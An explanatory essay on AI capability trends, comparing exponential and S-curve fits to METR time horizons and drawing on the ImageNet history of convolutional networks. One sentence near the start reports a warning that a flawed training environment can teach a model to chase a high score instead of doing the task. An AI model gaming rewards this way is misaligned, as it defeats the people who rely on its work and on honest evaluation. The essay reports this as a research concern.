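From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, with much better pretraining, scored 12 points below o3. Scores also rose across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5, at the same pretraining loss. Part of the difference in OpenAI's figures comes from the extra compute reasoning models use on each answer, so the table does not isolate the effect of training. Epoch AI nevertheless finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four capability measures it examined, and names reasoning models as the cause.

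This new source of capability depended on an older one, pretraining. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was the first of its models to make productive use of a written chain of reasoning, which later led to reasoning models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes such techniques as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from pretraining. The o3 figures show how much difference these techniques can make. But reinforcement learning can reward only what a model at least occasionally gets right, so it would have had less to reward in a weaker base model.

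Reinforcement learning depends on answers that a program can check, and it also amplifies mistakes in the checking. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and rewards, and Kaplan warns that a flaw in one of them can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task.

Cost is another limit, and it helps explain why a new method tends to produce a jump followed by slower gains. Suppose a company spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and one on reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%. The next raises it by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. If each brings a similar gain in capability, the company can afford the early ones almost at once, but it can afford later ones only as its whole budget grows, as was always the case with increases in pretraining.

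### Why frontier models became smaller after GPT-4

The number of parameters grew about 1,000-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and another tenfold to GPT-4, which had an estimated 1.8 trillion, but later models were smaller. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimates that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. The companies had not published these numbers, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which also generated text two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4. Only a much smaller model could run that fast at that price. Erdil says the estimate for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two, but even at twice the estimated size it would be far smaller than GPT-4.

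Demand was the main reason developers began training smaller models on far more text than Chinchilla's ratio recommends. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, while answering takes about two. Answering has therefore used as much compute as training once a model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it did in training. For a model like GPT-3, with 300 billion training tokens, that point comes at 900 billion. Before ChatGPT, developers had little reason to plan for so much use. Afterwards, smaller models made sense because halving the number of parameters halves the compute needed for each answer.

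Distillation, or training a small model to imitate a large one, recovered much of the quality that smaller models would otherwise have lost. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both used it. Chinchilla had already shifted the balance from model size towards training text. Reasoning models added another reason to keep models small, since a model that writes ten hidden tokens for every one the user sees has to be cheap and fast to run. Companies also began to use compute to generate high-quality training text, which makes training more expensive without making the model larger.

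A smaller model can take more compute to train, because a company that halves the parameters and quadruples the text doubles its compute. Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because the switch to Chinchilla's ratio and the sudden rise in demand were one-off events, and very small models probably lack the pattern recognition that hard problems require. Gwern had predicted in 2022 that Chinchilla would stop the growth of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Models got better in 2023 and 2024 while getting smaller, so anyone who tracked progress by size alone would have seen a reversal.

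### A few breakthroughs or many small ones?

Developers also find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that this efficiency has grown about threefold a year over the past decade, and sixfold for recent models. They attribute most of the gain to many incremental changes, and less to breakthroughs like the transformer.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how such changes accumulate. In this public contest, participants train a small language model to a fixed level of loss as fast as they can. They cut the training time 15-fold with 21 separate changes, which affected nearly every part of the process, from the attention mechanism and the number format to the version of the underlying software. If all 21 had helped equally, each would have made training only 14% faster, too small a gain to seem like a breakthrough.

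However, experiments on small models may miss breakthroughs. Some inventions save the same share of compute at every scale, while others improve the exponent of the scaling law, so the saving grows with the size of the training run. Suppose an old design removes 15% of the avoidable loss with each tenfold increase in compute, and a new one removes 20%. After one tenfold increase, the old design would need 2.4 times as much compute to match the new one. After four, it would need 31 times as much, so an invention that looked like a modest refinement in a small experiment would look like a breakthrough in a large one.

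The transformer seems to fit this description. Charts of the best perplexity over time show at most a change of slope when it arrived, not a sudden drop. Its benefits came over the following years, as companies trained larger and larger models. A count of breakthroughs therefore depends on the scale at which they are measured, and the contest's 21 small changes do not rule out a few large ones in frontier models.

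This reflects a wider disagreement over how inventors search for new technology. In a continuous search, each small change leads to something that still works. Evolution works this way, and so does neural network training, which adjusts the parameters a little at a time. People who expect the next big advance in AI to be abrupt argue that inventors search differently, since nobody arrived at the aeroplane by gradually modifying a carriage, or at the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. By the same reasoning, small adjustments to language models may never lead to human-level AI, which may instead come from a line of research that few people now take seriously.

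Their opponents reply that a large supply of small improvements is enough for steady progress, even without a continuous path between designs. They add that even the transformer was less of a leap than it looks in hindsight. It combined several other ideas with attention, which researchers had introduced for machine translation about three years earlier.

Much of this dispute comes from confusing changes in design with changes in performance. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. Its supporters improve it, and everyone else switches once it is slightly better. The design then changes completely, but the best available performance hardly moves. The early motor car, for example, was only a little better than a horse. There are exceptions, such as neural machine translation, which overtook the older hand-built systems within a few years of 2014. Still, a completely new design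 is poor evidence that capability will jump, and smooth progress in capability gives little reason to expect the design to stay the same.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

A smooth total can also hide jumps within a single model. One explanation for the steady fall in log loss is that it adds up hundreds or thousands of small S-curves, one for each thing the model learns.

A skill may matter for only one token in 10,000, such as carrying a digit in a long addition. If the model's probability for the right token in those places rises from 10% to 90%, its loss on them falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but its average loss over all tokens falls by only about 0.0002. A user who needs the addition sees a useless model become useful, while the loss curve barely changes. If the model learns thousands of such skills at different points as its compute grows, the small drops add up to a smooth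 curve.

This would also explain some of the diminishing returns. Gwern notes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that a model memorises an enormous number of facts before it learns much reasoning, because facts often help it predict text and reasoning rarely does. The skills it learns later therefore lower the loss by less, though they may be the ones users care about most.

The explanation remains a hypothesis, since nobody has broken a large model's loss down into its separate skills. OpenAI could forecast the loss of its models, but Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level. The hypothesis accounts for this, which a smooth curve alone cannot. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when log loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI does not know what they will be. The smooth curve is also not guaranteed to continue, and it would flatten if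 models stopped learning new things from their training text.

### How release dates create jumps

Outsiders see a company's progress only when it releases a model. Suppose a company's internal models improve by one index point a month. If it releases its latest model every month, the public sees a one-point gain each month, but if it releases one every six months, the public sees no change for five months and then a six-point jump.

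A change in the delay before release also distorts the apparent pace. Suppose a company finishes one model in January and releases it in July, then finishes the next the following January and releases it in February. A year of progress seems to have taken seven months. Over a long period these effects cancel out, unless the delay keeps growing or shrinking.

Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Selected organisations had access from April, so the model's place on a chart of progress depends on whether the chart uses February, April or June.

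Kaplan's article makes it possible to compare public and internal progress directly. The table gives AECI scores from 机器之心's account.

| Month in 2026 | Newly released Claude model | Unreleased model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

Between August and November, the unreleased models gained 10.5 points and the released ones 4.8. Three models are too few to establish a rate, but the gap between unreleased and released models was clearly growing. When Anthropic releases a model as good as its best internal one from November, the public will see a rise of about seven points. The unreleased model from September had already made about a third of that gain.

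### How much of the progress came from compute?

GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, which explains much of the improvement between them. Larger training runs explain far less of the later progress at Anthropic. Kaplan's article and a post by his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so a Claude model trained with just under 10²⁶ used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, more than three years later.

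Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability in recent years. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose better methods had made compute three times as effective every year since 2020. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, so effective compute would have grown about 13.5-fold a year. From GPT-4 to a November 2026 Claude model trained with 10²⁶ operations, training compute grew only about 1.5-fold a year, so effective compute would have grown about 4.6-fold a year. Progress should therefore have slowed sharply if efficiency had kept improving at its old rate, but measured progress has sped up since 2024. Methods must have improved faster than before, and reinforcement learning is the most obvious addition.

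The index scores do not follow pretraining loss closely either. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, but ECI scores had not accelerated comparably. Capability therefore does not improve at a fixed rate as compute increases or loss falls.

But a single training run is only part of a company's compute. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, generating training text and reinforcement learning. When a company distils a large model into a smaller one, the compute used to train the smaller model is a poor guide to the total behind it. OpenAI attributes its faster pretraining progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, but does not separate the two causes.

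Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run. If he is right, capability would not level off just because training runs stopped growing. A shortage of compute for experiments could still cause a plateau, even if training runs did not shrink, because developers would find new methods more slowly.

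## Do the data fit an exponential, an S-curve or a series of S-curves?

METR's time horizons are usually used to test this question, because they cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to those of 2026 on one scale. An S-curve fitted to them failed within weeks of publication. METR's 2025 exponential also proved too slow, though a steeper one has held up better. A series of S-curves can resemble an exponential so closely that the two are hard to distinguish with existing measurements.

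### METR's exponential fit

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the 50% time horizons of 11 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025. The line corresponds to the time horizon doubling every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Its R², the share of the variation it accounts for, was at least 0.96 in every version of the data and method they tried.

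They also tried a straight line in plain minutes and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but both fitted poorly. They considered an S-curve but did not fit one, because its early part looks like an exponential. Without any sign of levelling off, they wrote, it was essentially impossible to predict when or whether a plateau would come. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still gives this reason and adds that small differences in the data would lead to "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

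A high R² is weaker evidence of exponential growth than it looks, because an exponential fitted to most of the first half of a perfect S-curve can have an R² above 0.99.

A second check by Kwa and colleagues is more convincing. They fitted a line to the longer tasks and to models from 2023 to 2025 only, and got a doubling time of 191 days. Extended backwards, the line roughly matched the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which they had left out of the fit. But when they kept only models from 2024, the doubling time fell to about three months, an early sign that the rate was not constant.

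### The competing S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued growth. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, used the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art when they were released. The earliest was GPT-2 and the latest was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. They fitted the logistic curve

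h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the timing. A computer searched for the values that gave the smallest mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between the curve and METR's horizons. The resulting curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

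Ge and colleagues present this date as a correction, because they understood METR to have placed the inflection far in the future. But the original version of METR's paper says only that nobody can predict the date from such data.

They then proposed an explanation for the shape, in which a model's horizon is the product of two parts:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)).

Here b is the capability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason. Because the parts multiply, reasoning adds more to a better base model. If reasoning quadruples the horizon, it adds three minutes to a one-minute horizon and 30 minutes to a ten-minute horizon.

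When both parts are S-curves, the base curve has its inflection on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. On this account, bigger models and more data drove progress until they became too expensive, and then reasoning did. Without another breakthrough of similar size, progress would level off.

Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined pieces) for the two parts. The table gives their reported errors and the square root of each, which is a typical miss in minutes.

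| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

They warn against reading too much into these numbers, because they measured every error on the same models they used for fitting, and their curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's. The fitting methods also differ. The single S-curve minimises exactly the error in the table, while METR's exponential minimises error in logarithms and the two-part curves aim to predict success on individual tasks.

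The two-part exponential in the last row becomes a plain exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so its best fit must have an error no higher than METR's 340. The error of 2,875 therefore comes from the fitting method and is not evidence against exponential growth.

### Why the choice of error decides the answer

If a curve's error is measured in minutes, it depends almost entirely on the newest models, because they have the longest time horizons. Measuring the error in logarithms instead shows how many doublings the curve is off by, whether the horizon is short or long. The table compares two hypothetical errors.

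| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% too low for a horizon of 160 minutes | 1,024 | 0.1 |
| 100 times too low for a horizon of 9 seconds | 0.02 | 44 |

The first miss is tens of thousands of times larger than the second when measured in minutes, but hundreds of times smaller when measured in doublings. A curve can therefore minimise error in minutes without fitting any of the data from before about 2024.

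Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their S-curve in the text, but we can work it out because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 59 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, at about 138. A straight line between them passes through roughly 108 minutes on 6 June, the curve's inflection point, so the ceiling is about twice that, or roughly three and a half hours.

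A logistic curve with that ceiling and that inflection date, steep enough to match the models of 2025, gives GPT-4 a time horizon of less than half a minute, whereas METR measured 5.4 minutes. It gives GPT-3 about a hundredth of a second, whereas the measured value was about nine seconds. Early on, the curve doubles every three months or faster, while the measured horizons took about seven months to double. These misses don't show up in the error table because they amount to only a few minutes.

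A logistic curve fitted to logarithms would have given a different answer. On a logarithmic axis, such a curve can bend only downwards. Because METR's data had been bending upwards since 2024, the best fit would have had a ceiling so high that the curve was practically an exponential, with no inflection point near the data.

Measuring errors in plain minutes is reasonable for someone who mainly wants to know how many hours of work the next model can do. But the uncertainty in METR's horizons is proportional to their length, often a factor of two in each direction, which gives a range of about 70 to 275 minutes for GPT-5. The S-curve typically misses by 5 minutes and the exponential by 18. Both errors are far smaller than that uncertainty, so the difference between them is little evidence of which shape is right.

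### What happened next

On 19 December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR published a horizon of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was above the ceiling. That result alone could not refute the S-curve, because METR's uncertainty range began below two hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 provided stronger evidence against the S-curve, which predicted about three hours. METR added the model on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, and first estimated about 14.5 hours. The corrected figure is 11 hours 59 minutes.

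METR measured Opus 4.6 on its revised set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 1.55 times as long as on the old set. Dividing Opus 4.6's horizon by 1.55 to roughly adjust for this gives 7.7 hours, still more than twice the ceiling. On the revised tasks, the frontier horizon also grew by about 505 minutes in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, more than twice its growth in all the years up to GPT-5. If the inflection had been in June 2025, the horizon would have grown by fewer minutes per month from then on.

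METR's original exponential also failed this test. If the horizon had doubled every 212 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, it would have reached about three hours in February 2026, the same as the S-curve's forecast. The trend for models since 2024, a doubling every 109 days on the old tasks, gives almost nine hours. METR had published that rate before it measured Opus 4.6. The result therefore favours a steeper exponential over both the S-curve and the original exponential.

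In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for premature S-curve predictions. Repeated official forecasts that growth in solar power would level off rank second, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilize rank third.

The criticism of the curve is fair, but it is a little unfair to the paper. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own. Both curves failed within weeks, which supports their point about fragility. But they also wrongly claimed that the inflection point had already passed. A later version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, repeats that claim under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

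The two-part curve needs a separate test, because it was designed to stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off. At METR's original rate, the horizon would have been about five hours in July. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached about 16 hours in April, or roughly ten hours on the old tasks.

The base model's S-curve has also matched later progress poorly. OpenAI's pretraining stalled about when expected, but it recovered in 2026. Reasoning was supposed to pass its inflection point in June 2026, but there has been no sign of a slowdown since. In November METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America reported, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the earlier trend.

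### How reliable is the estimate for Opus 4.6?

The horizon of Opus 4.6 is uncertain enough to raise the question of whether the S-curve could still fit the data. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR researcher Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the original estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

The estimate fell to 12 hours because METR removed a penalty in its software that had made each model's success curve too flat, according to its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. A flatter curve falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so for the strongest models it drops to 50% at too long a task length. The change lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and hardly affected those of older models.

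The note also describes how failing easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial, and the formula can fit such failures only by flattening the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

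Most other reasonable choices also reduce the estimate:

- Different success curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a few RE-Bench tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.
- Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers recent horizons by 10% to 15%.
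- Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower them by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

METR estimated the lengths of most of the longest tasks without timing anyone. About 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are the most likely to be overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the models that can do them.

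Even 7 hours 11 minutes is equivalent to 4.6 hours on the old tasks, above the S-curve's ceiling. The bottom of the confidence interval, 5 hours, is equivalent to about 3.2 hours, slightly below the ceiling. Opus 4.6 alone therefore makes the S-curve very unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The case against it is much stronger when the earlier Opus 4.5 and the later Mythos are included, though METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

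Errors in the human times affect the estimated growth rate much less than they affect any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raises them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor wouldn't make the S-curve fit better either, because it would also have raised the ceiling fitted to those horizons.

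ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the estimated doubling time would be wrong.

### What the theorem about S-curves proves

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens when several S-curves multiply. They take k components, each a logistic curve, whose inflection points follow one another at equal intervals:

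f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα).

Each component stops contributing to growth once it is well past its inflection point, so the growth rate of the product is roughly the number of components that haven't reached their inflection points. This rate starts at k, drops by about one each time a component passes its inflection point, and ends near zero.

Suppose three components each improve a model's time horizon by 50% a year. Together they multiply it by 1.5³, or about 3.4, each year, which is close to METR's original trend. When one component levels off, growth falls to 2.25-fold a year. When a second does, it falls to 1.5-fold, and after the third it stops. To keep growth at 3.4-fold, developers need a new component each time an old one levels off.

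The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show when the plateau will come. That date depends on the number of components, which the theorem assumes is fixed. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether another breakthrough is likely requires knowledge of the field.

The theorem also implies that the growth rate of such a product can only fall, so its curve never bends upwards on a logarithmic axis. But METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, so a new component must have arrived or an existing one must have sped up. The two-part curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can bend upwards, because its term 1 + γ₂r stays close to 1 until reasoning begins to matter and then rises.

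Epoch AI found good evidence for that part of their account. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the logarithms of METR's horizons, using only models released before a certain date, and checked how well each curve predicted later releases. It then repeated the test with later dates. Across the horizons and two other measures, the most accurate fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

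For time horizons, this describes two exponentials with a jump between them, but the first half of a new S-curve would look the same. None of Epoch AI's eight curves was an S-curve, so the test shows that reasoning started a new, faster trend but doesn't show whether that trend will level off.

### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

A series of S-curves can closely match an exponential. Suppose a new approach arrives every 24 months, each with a ceiling ten times as high as the last. A tenfold increase is log₂(10), or about 3.32, doublings, so the best available horizon doubles every 24/3.32 = 7.2 months on average. That is almost exactly METR's original figure, even though each approach levels off.

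The first approach in the table has a ceiling of 100 minutes and reaches its inflection point in month 0. The second has a ceiling of 1,000 minutes and reaches its inflection point in month 24, and a third follows in month 48. Each doubles every three months at first. The "best available" column shows whichever approach is ahead.

| Month | Best available (minutes) | Growth over the last six months | True exponential (minutes) |
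|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | | 50 |
| 6 | 80 | 60% | 89 |
| 12 | 94 | 18% | 158 |
| 18 | 200 | 113% | 281 |
| 24 | 500 | 150% | 500 |
| 30 | 800 | 60% | 889 |
| 36 | 941 | 18% | 1,581 |
| 42 | 2,000 | 113% | 2,812 |
| 48 | 5,000 | 150% | 5,000 |

In month 12, an analyst would see growth slowing sharply and could correctly calculate that the current approach has a ceiling of 100 minutes. But a forecast that no model would exceed 100 minutes would be wrong within six months. The new approach already exists in month 12, but at 59 minutes it is behind the old one and easy to overlook.

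If nobody invents the third approach, the horizon in month 48 is just under 1,000 minutes instead of 5,000, but the data up to month 36 are the same.

### What data would tell them apart?

The series of S-curves in the example stays within roughly a factor of two of the exponential. METR's uncertainty for a single model is often just as large, so one model's horizon is not enough to tell which curve fits. Comparisons between models are more precise, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all their horizons in the same direction. Measurements every month or two could therefore reveal the pattern of slow and fast half-years.

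This works only if difficulty rises evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. A model whose ability improves steadily will therefore move through that range quickly and then slow down, which looks like a step even without a new approach. Steps in the time horizons would be convincing only if they also appeared on other tests, at the same dates rather than at the same task lengths.

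Tracking each approach separately would be more informative than tracking the frontier. If the S-curve account is right, models built with an older approach should level off while newer ones pull ahead. Non-reasoning models have improved more slowly on the Epoch Capabilities Index since late 2024, as this account predicts. But they are still improving, and they may have slowed because developers put less effort into them.

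Time horizons show one clear change of pace, when reasoning models arrived, and one change isn't enough to establish how often new approaches appear. That would take several changes, and people would have to agree in advance on what counts as a new approach. Otherwise, a supporter of the S-curve account could attribute any continued growth to another breakthrough, which would make the account impossible to test.

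### Could growth be faster than exponential?

The shrinking doubling times have led some people to suggest a fourth shape. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes that AI capability grows "superexponentially", which it defines as having a positive third derivative, meaning that the acceleration is increasing. Orban's detector for such "jolts" caught 85% to 95% of them in simulated data and raised false alarms in 5% to 15% of cases. The paper leaves testing on real models to future work.

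The definition is too loose to settle the matter, because an ordinary exponential also has a positive third derivative, as does a logistic curve until it reaches about 21% of its ceiling. A better test is whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. METR's doubling time has shrunk since 2019, but a single change from a slower exponential to a faster one would explain that equally well. In Epoch AI's comparison, several continuously accelerating curves predicted almost as accurately as the pair of straight lines.

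Kwa and colleagues point out that if AI ever matched human experts on tasks of every length, its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to outgrow any exponential to get there. This follows from how the horizon is defined, and such a system could still have limited abilities. It would only have to succeed about as often on a task that takes people ten years as on one that takes them a day.

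## What does the history of convolutional networks show?

People who expect language models to plateau often compare them to convolutional networks, the programs that transformed image recognition in the 2010s. On the field's main test, the error rate dropped suddenly in 2012 and was falling by less than a percentage point a year by 2017. The 2012 jump was further ahead of its trend than GPT-4 was, but most of the improvement came after 2012.

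### How a convolutional network processes a picture

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. A convolutional network processes this grid with filters, which are small squares of numbers called weights. It lays a filter over part of the picture, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. For example, a 3×3 filter might have −1 in each cell of its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column. On a patch of even brightness, the sum is zero. If the brightness is 10 in the left column and 90 in the right one, the sum is 3 × (90 − 10) = 240. The network slides the filter across the whole picture to produce a map of where dark turns to light.

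The filter uses the same weights at every position, so if it responds to a cat's ear in one corner of a picture, it also responds to it in the others. It needs 27 weights for a colour picture, nine for each of the three colours, while a unit connected to every pixel of a 224×224 colour picture would need 150,528. With fewer weights, the network can learn from fewer examples.

Each layer of the network has many filters, which work on the maps that the previous layer produced. Two layers of 3×3 filters together cover a 5×5 patch, and three cover a 7×7 patch. Most networks also shrink the maps along the way, so later filters respond to larger parts of the picture. The first layers typically detect edges and colours, and later ones detect textures, parts and whole objects. Training creates these filters without anyone designing them. It adjusts their weights to reduce the number of mistakes on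 labelled pictures, much as it adjusts the parameters of a language model.

### From LeNet to AlexNet

In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues published a convolutional network for reading handwritten digits. Later versions became known as LeNet. According to *Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed*, an essay from December 2024, one version misread 0.8% of the digits in a standard collection, and AT&T used the software to read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States.

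For more than a decade afterwards, most researchers in image recognition worked on other methods. They wrote programs to extract useful features from a picture, then trained a fairly simple classifier on those features. Few of them thought that much larger collections of pictures would help. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li spent more than two years building such a collection, ImageNet, despite discouragement from colleagues. It received little attention when she released it in 2009. It eventually held 14 million labelled pictures.

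AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They trained its 60 million parameters on two video-game graphics cards that cost about $500 each. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that its structure closely resembles LeNet's. AlexNet's improvements included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them, and a simpler function for passing signals between layers, which made the network easier to train.

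The basic design was therefore 23 years old when it produced the jump. Limited data and hardware had held it back, but so had a lack of good training methods. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe how the researcher Andrej Karpathy retrained the 1989 network with modern techniques and cut its error rate by more than half without more data or compute.

### The ImageNet error rate from 2010 to 2017

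Competitors trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and then ran them on new pictures. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and its top-5 error is the share of pictures for which no guess matched the official label.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the results up to 2014. The later figures come from the winners' papers and, for 2016, from ImageNet's official results. All the figures are for programs trained only on the competition's data.

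| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Fall relative to the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 5.1 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% |

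The winners of the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features, and every winner from 2012 onwards used convolutional networks. Clarifai averaged the predictions of several large networks. Google's GoogLeNet combined information at several scales and used extra layers to condense its feature maps, which reduced computation enough to make the network deeper and wider.

ResNet, from Microsoft, solved a problem that had kept networks from getting much deeper. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that an ordinary network with 34 layers made more mistakes than one with 18, even on the pictures it had trained on. In principle the deeper network could have done at least as well, because its extra layers only had to pass their input along unchanged. In practice, training failed to find that solution. He and colleagues therefore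 added shortcuts that carry the input x around a group of layers and add it to their output F(x):

y = F(x) + x.

If the extra layers aren't useful, they now only have to output zero, which is easier to learn. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error on its first guess fell from 28.5% to 25.0%, and it beat the 18-layer one. The team then trained a 152-layer network, and a group of such networks won the competition.

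The 2016 winner introduced no comparable idea. A description reposted in *ILSVRC2016 Hikvision팀과 Trimps-Soushen팀의 기법* shows that the team combined existing designs, including ResNet. Two other teams finished within 0.06 percentage points of the winner.

SENet added a small component to existing networks. The component averages each feature map over the whole picture and uses these averages to set each map's weight. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) reports that adding it to a 50-layer ResNet raised the computation per picture by only 0.26% and made the network almost as accurate as a 101-layer ResNet, which needed about twice as much computation.

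### Was 2012 a jump?

On a linear axis, the error rate falls gently from 2010 to 2011, then drops by more than nine points in 2012, clearly the largest drop. It falls steeply for another three years and then stays almost flat near the bottom of the chart.

On a logarithmic axis, the same series steepens in 2012 and keeps falling. The error rate fell by 9% from 2010 to 2011 and by an average of 39% a year from 2011 to 2015. The steepest drops came in 2014 and 2015, after the supposed jump in 2012. Even in the last two years, the error rate fell by an average of 21% a year, more than twice as fast as before AlexNet.

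*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures how far AlexNet was ahead of the earlier trend. It was three years ahead on the plain error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal (one divided by the error rate). On the logarithmic scale, the improvement in 2012 was worth about five years at the previous pace but took only one, which put AlexNet about four years ahead. AI Impacts considers the logarithm and the reciprocal more plausible scales than the plain error rate, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

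None of these figures reaches the ten years that AI Impacts was looking for, but AlexNet still counts as a jump. By comparison, GPT-4's time horizon was less than three months ahead of the trend in METR's original measurements.

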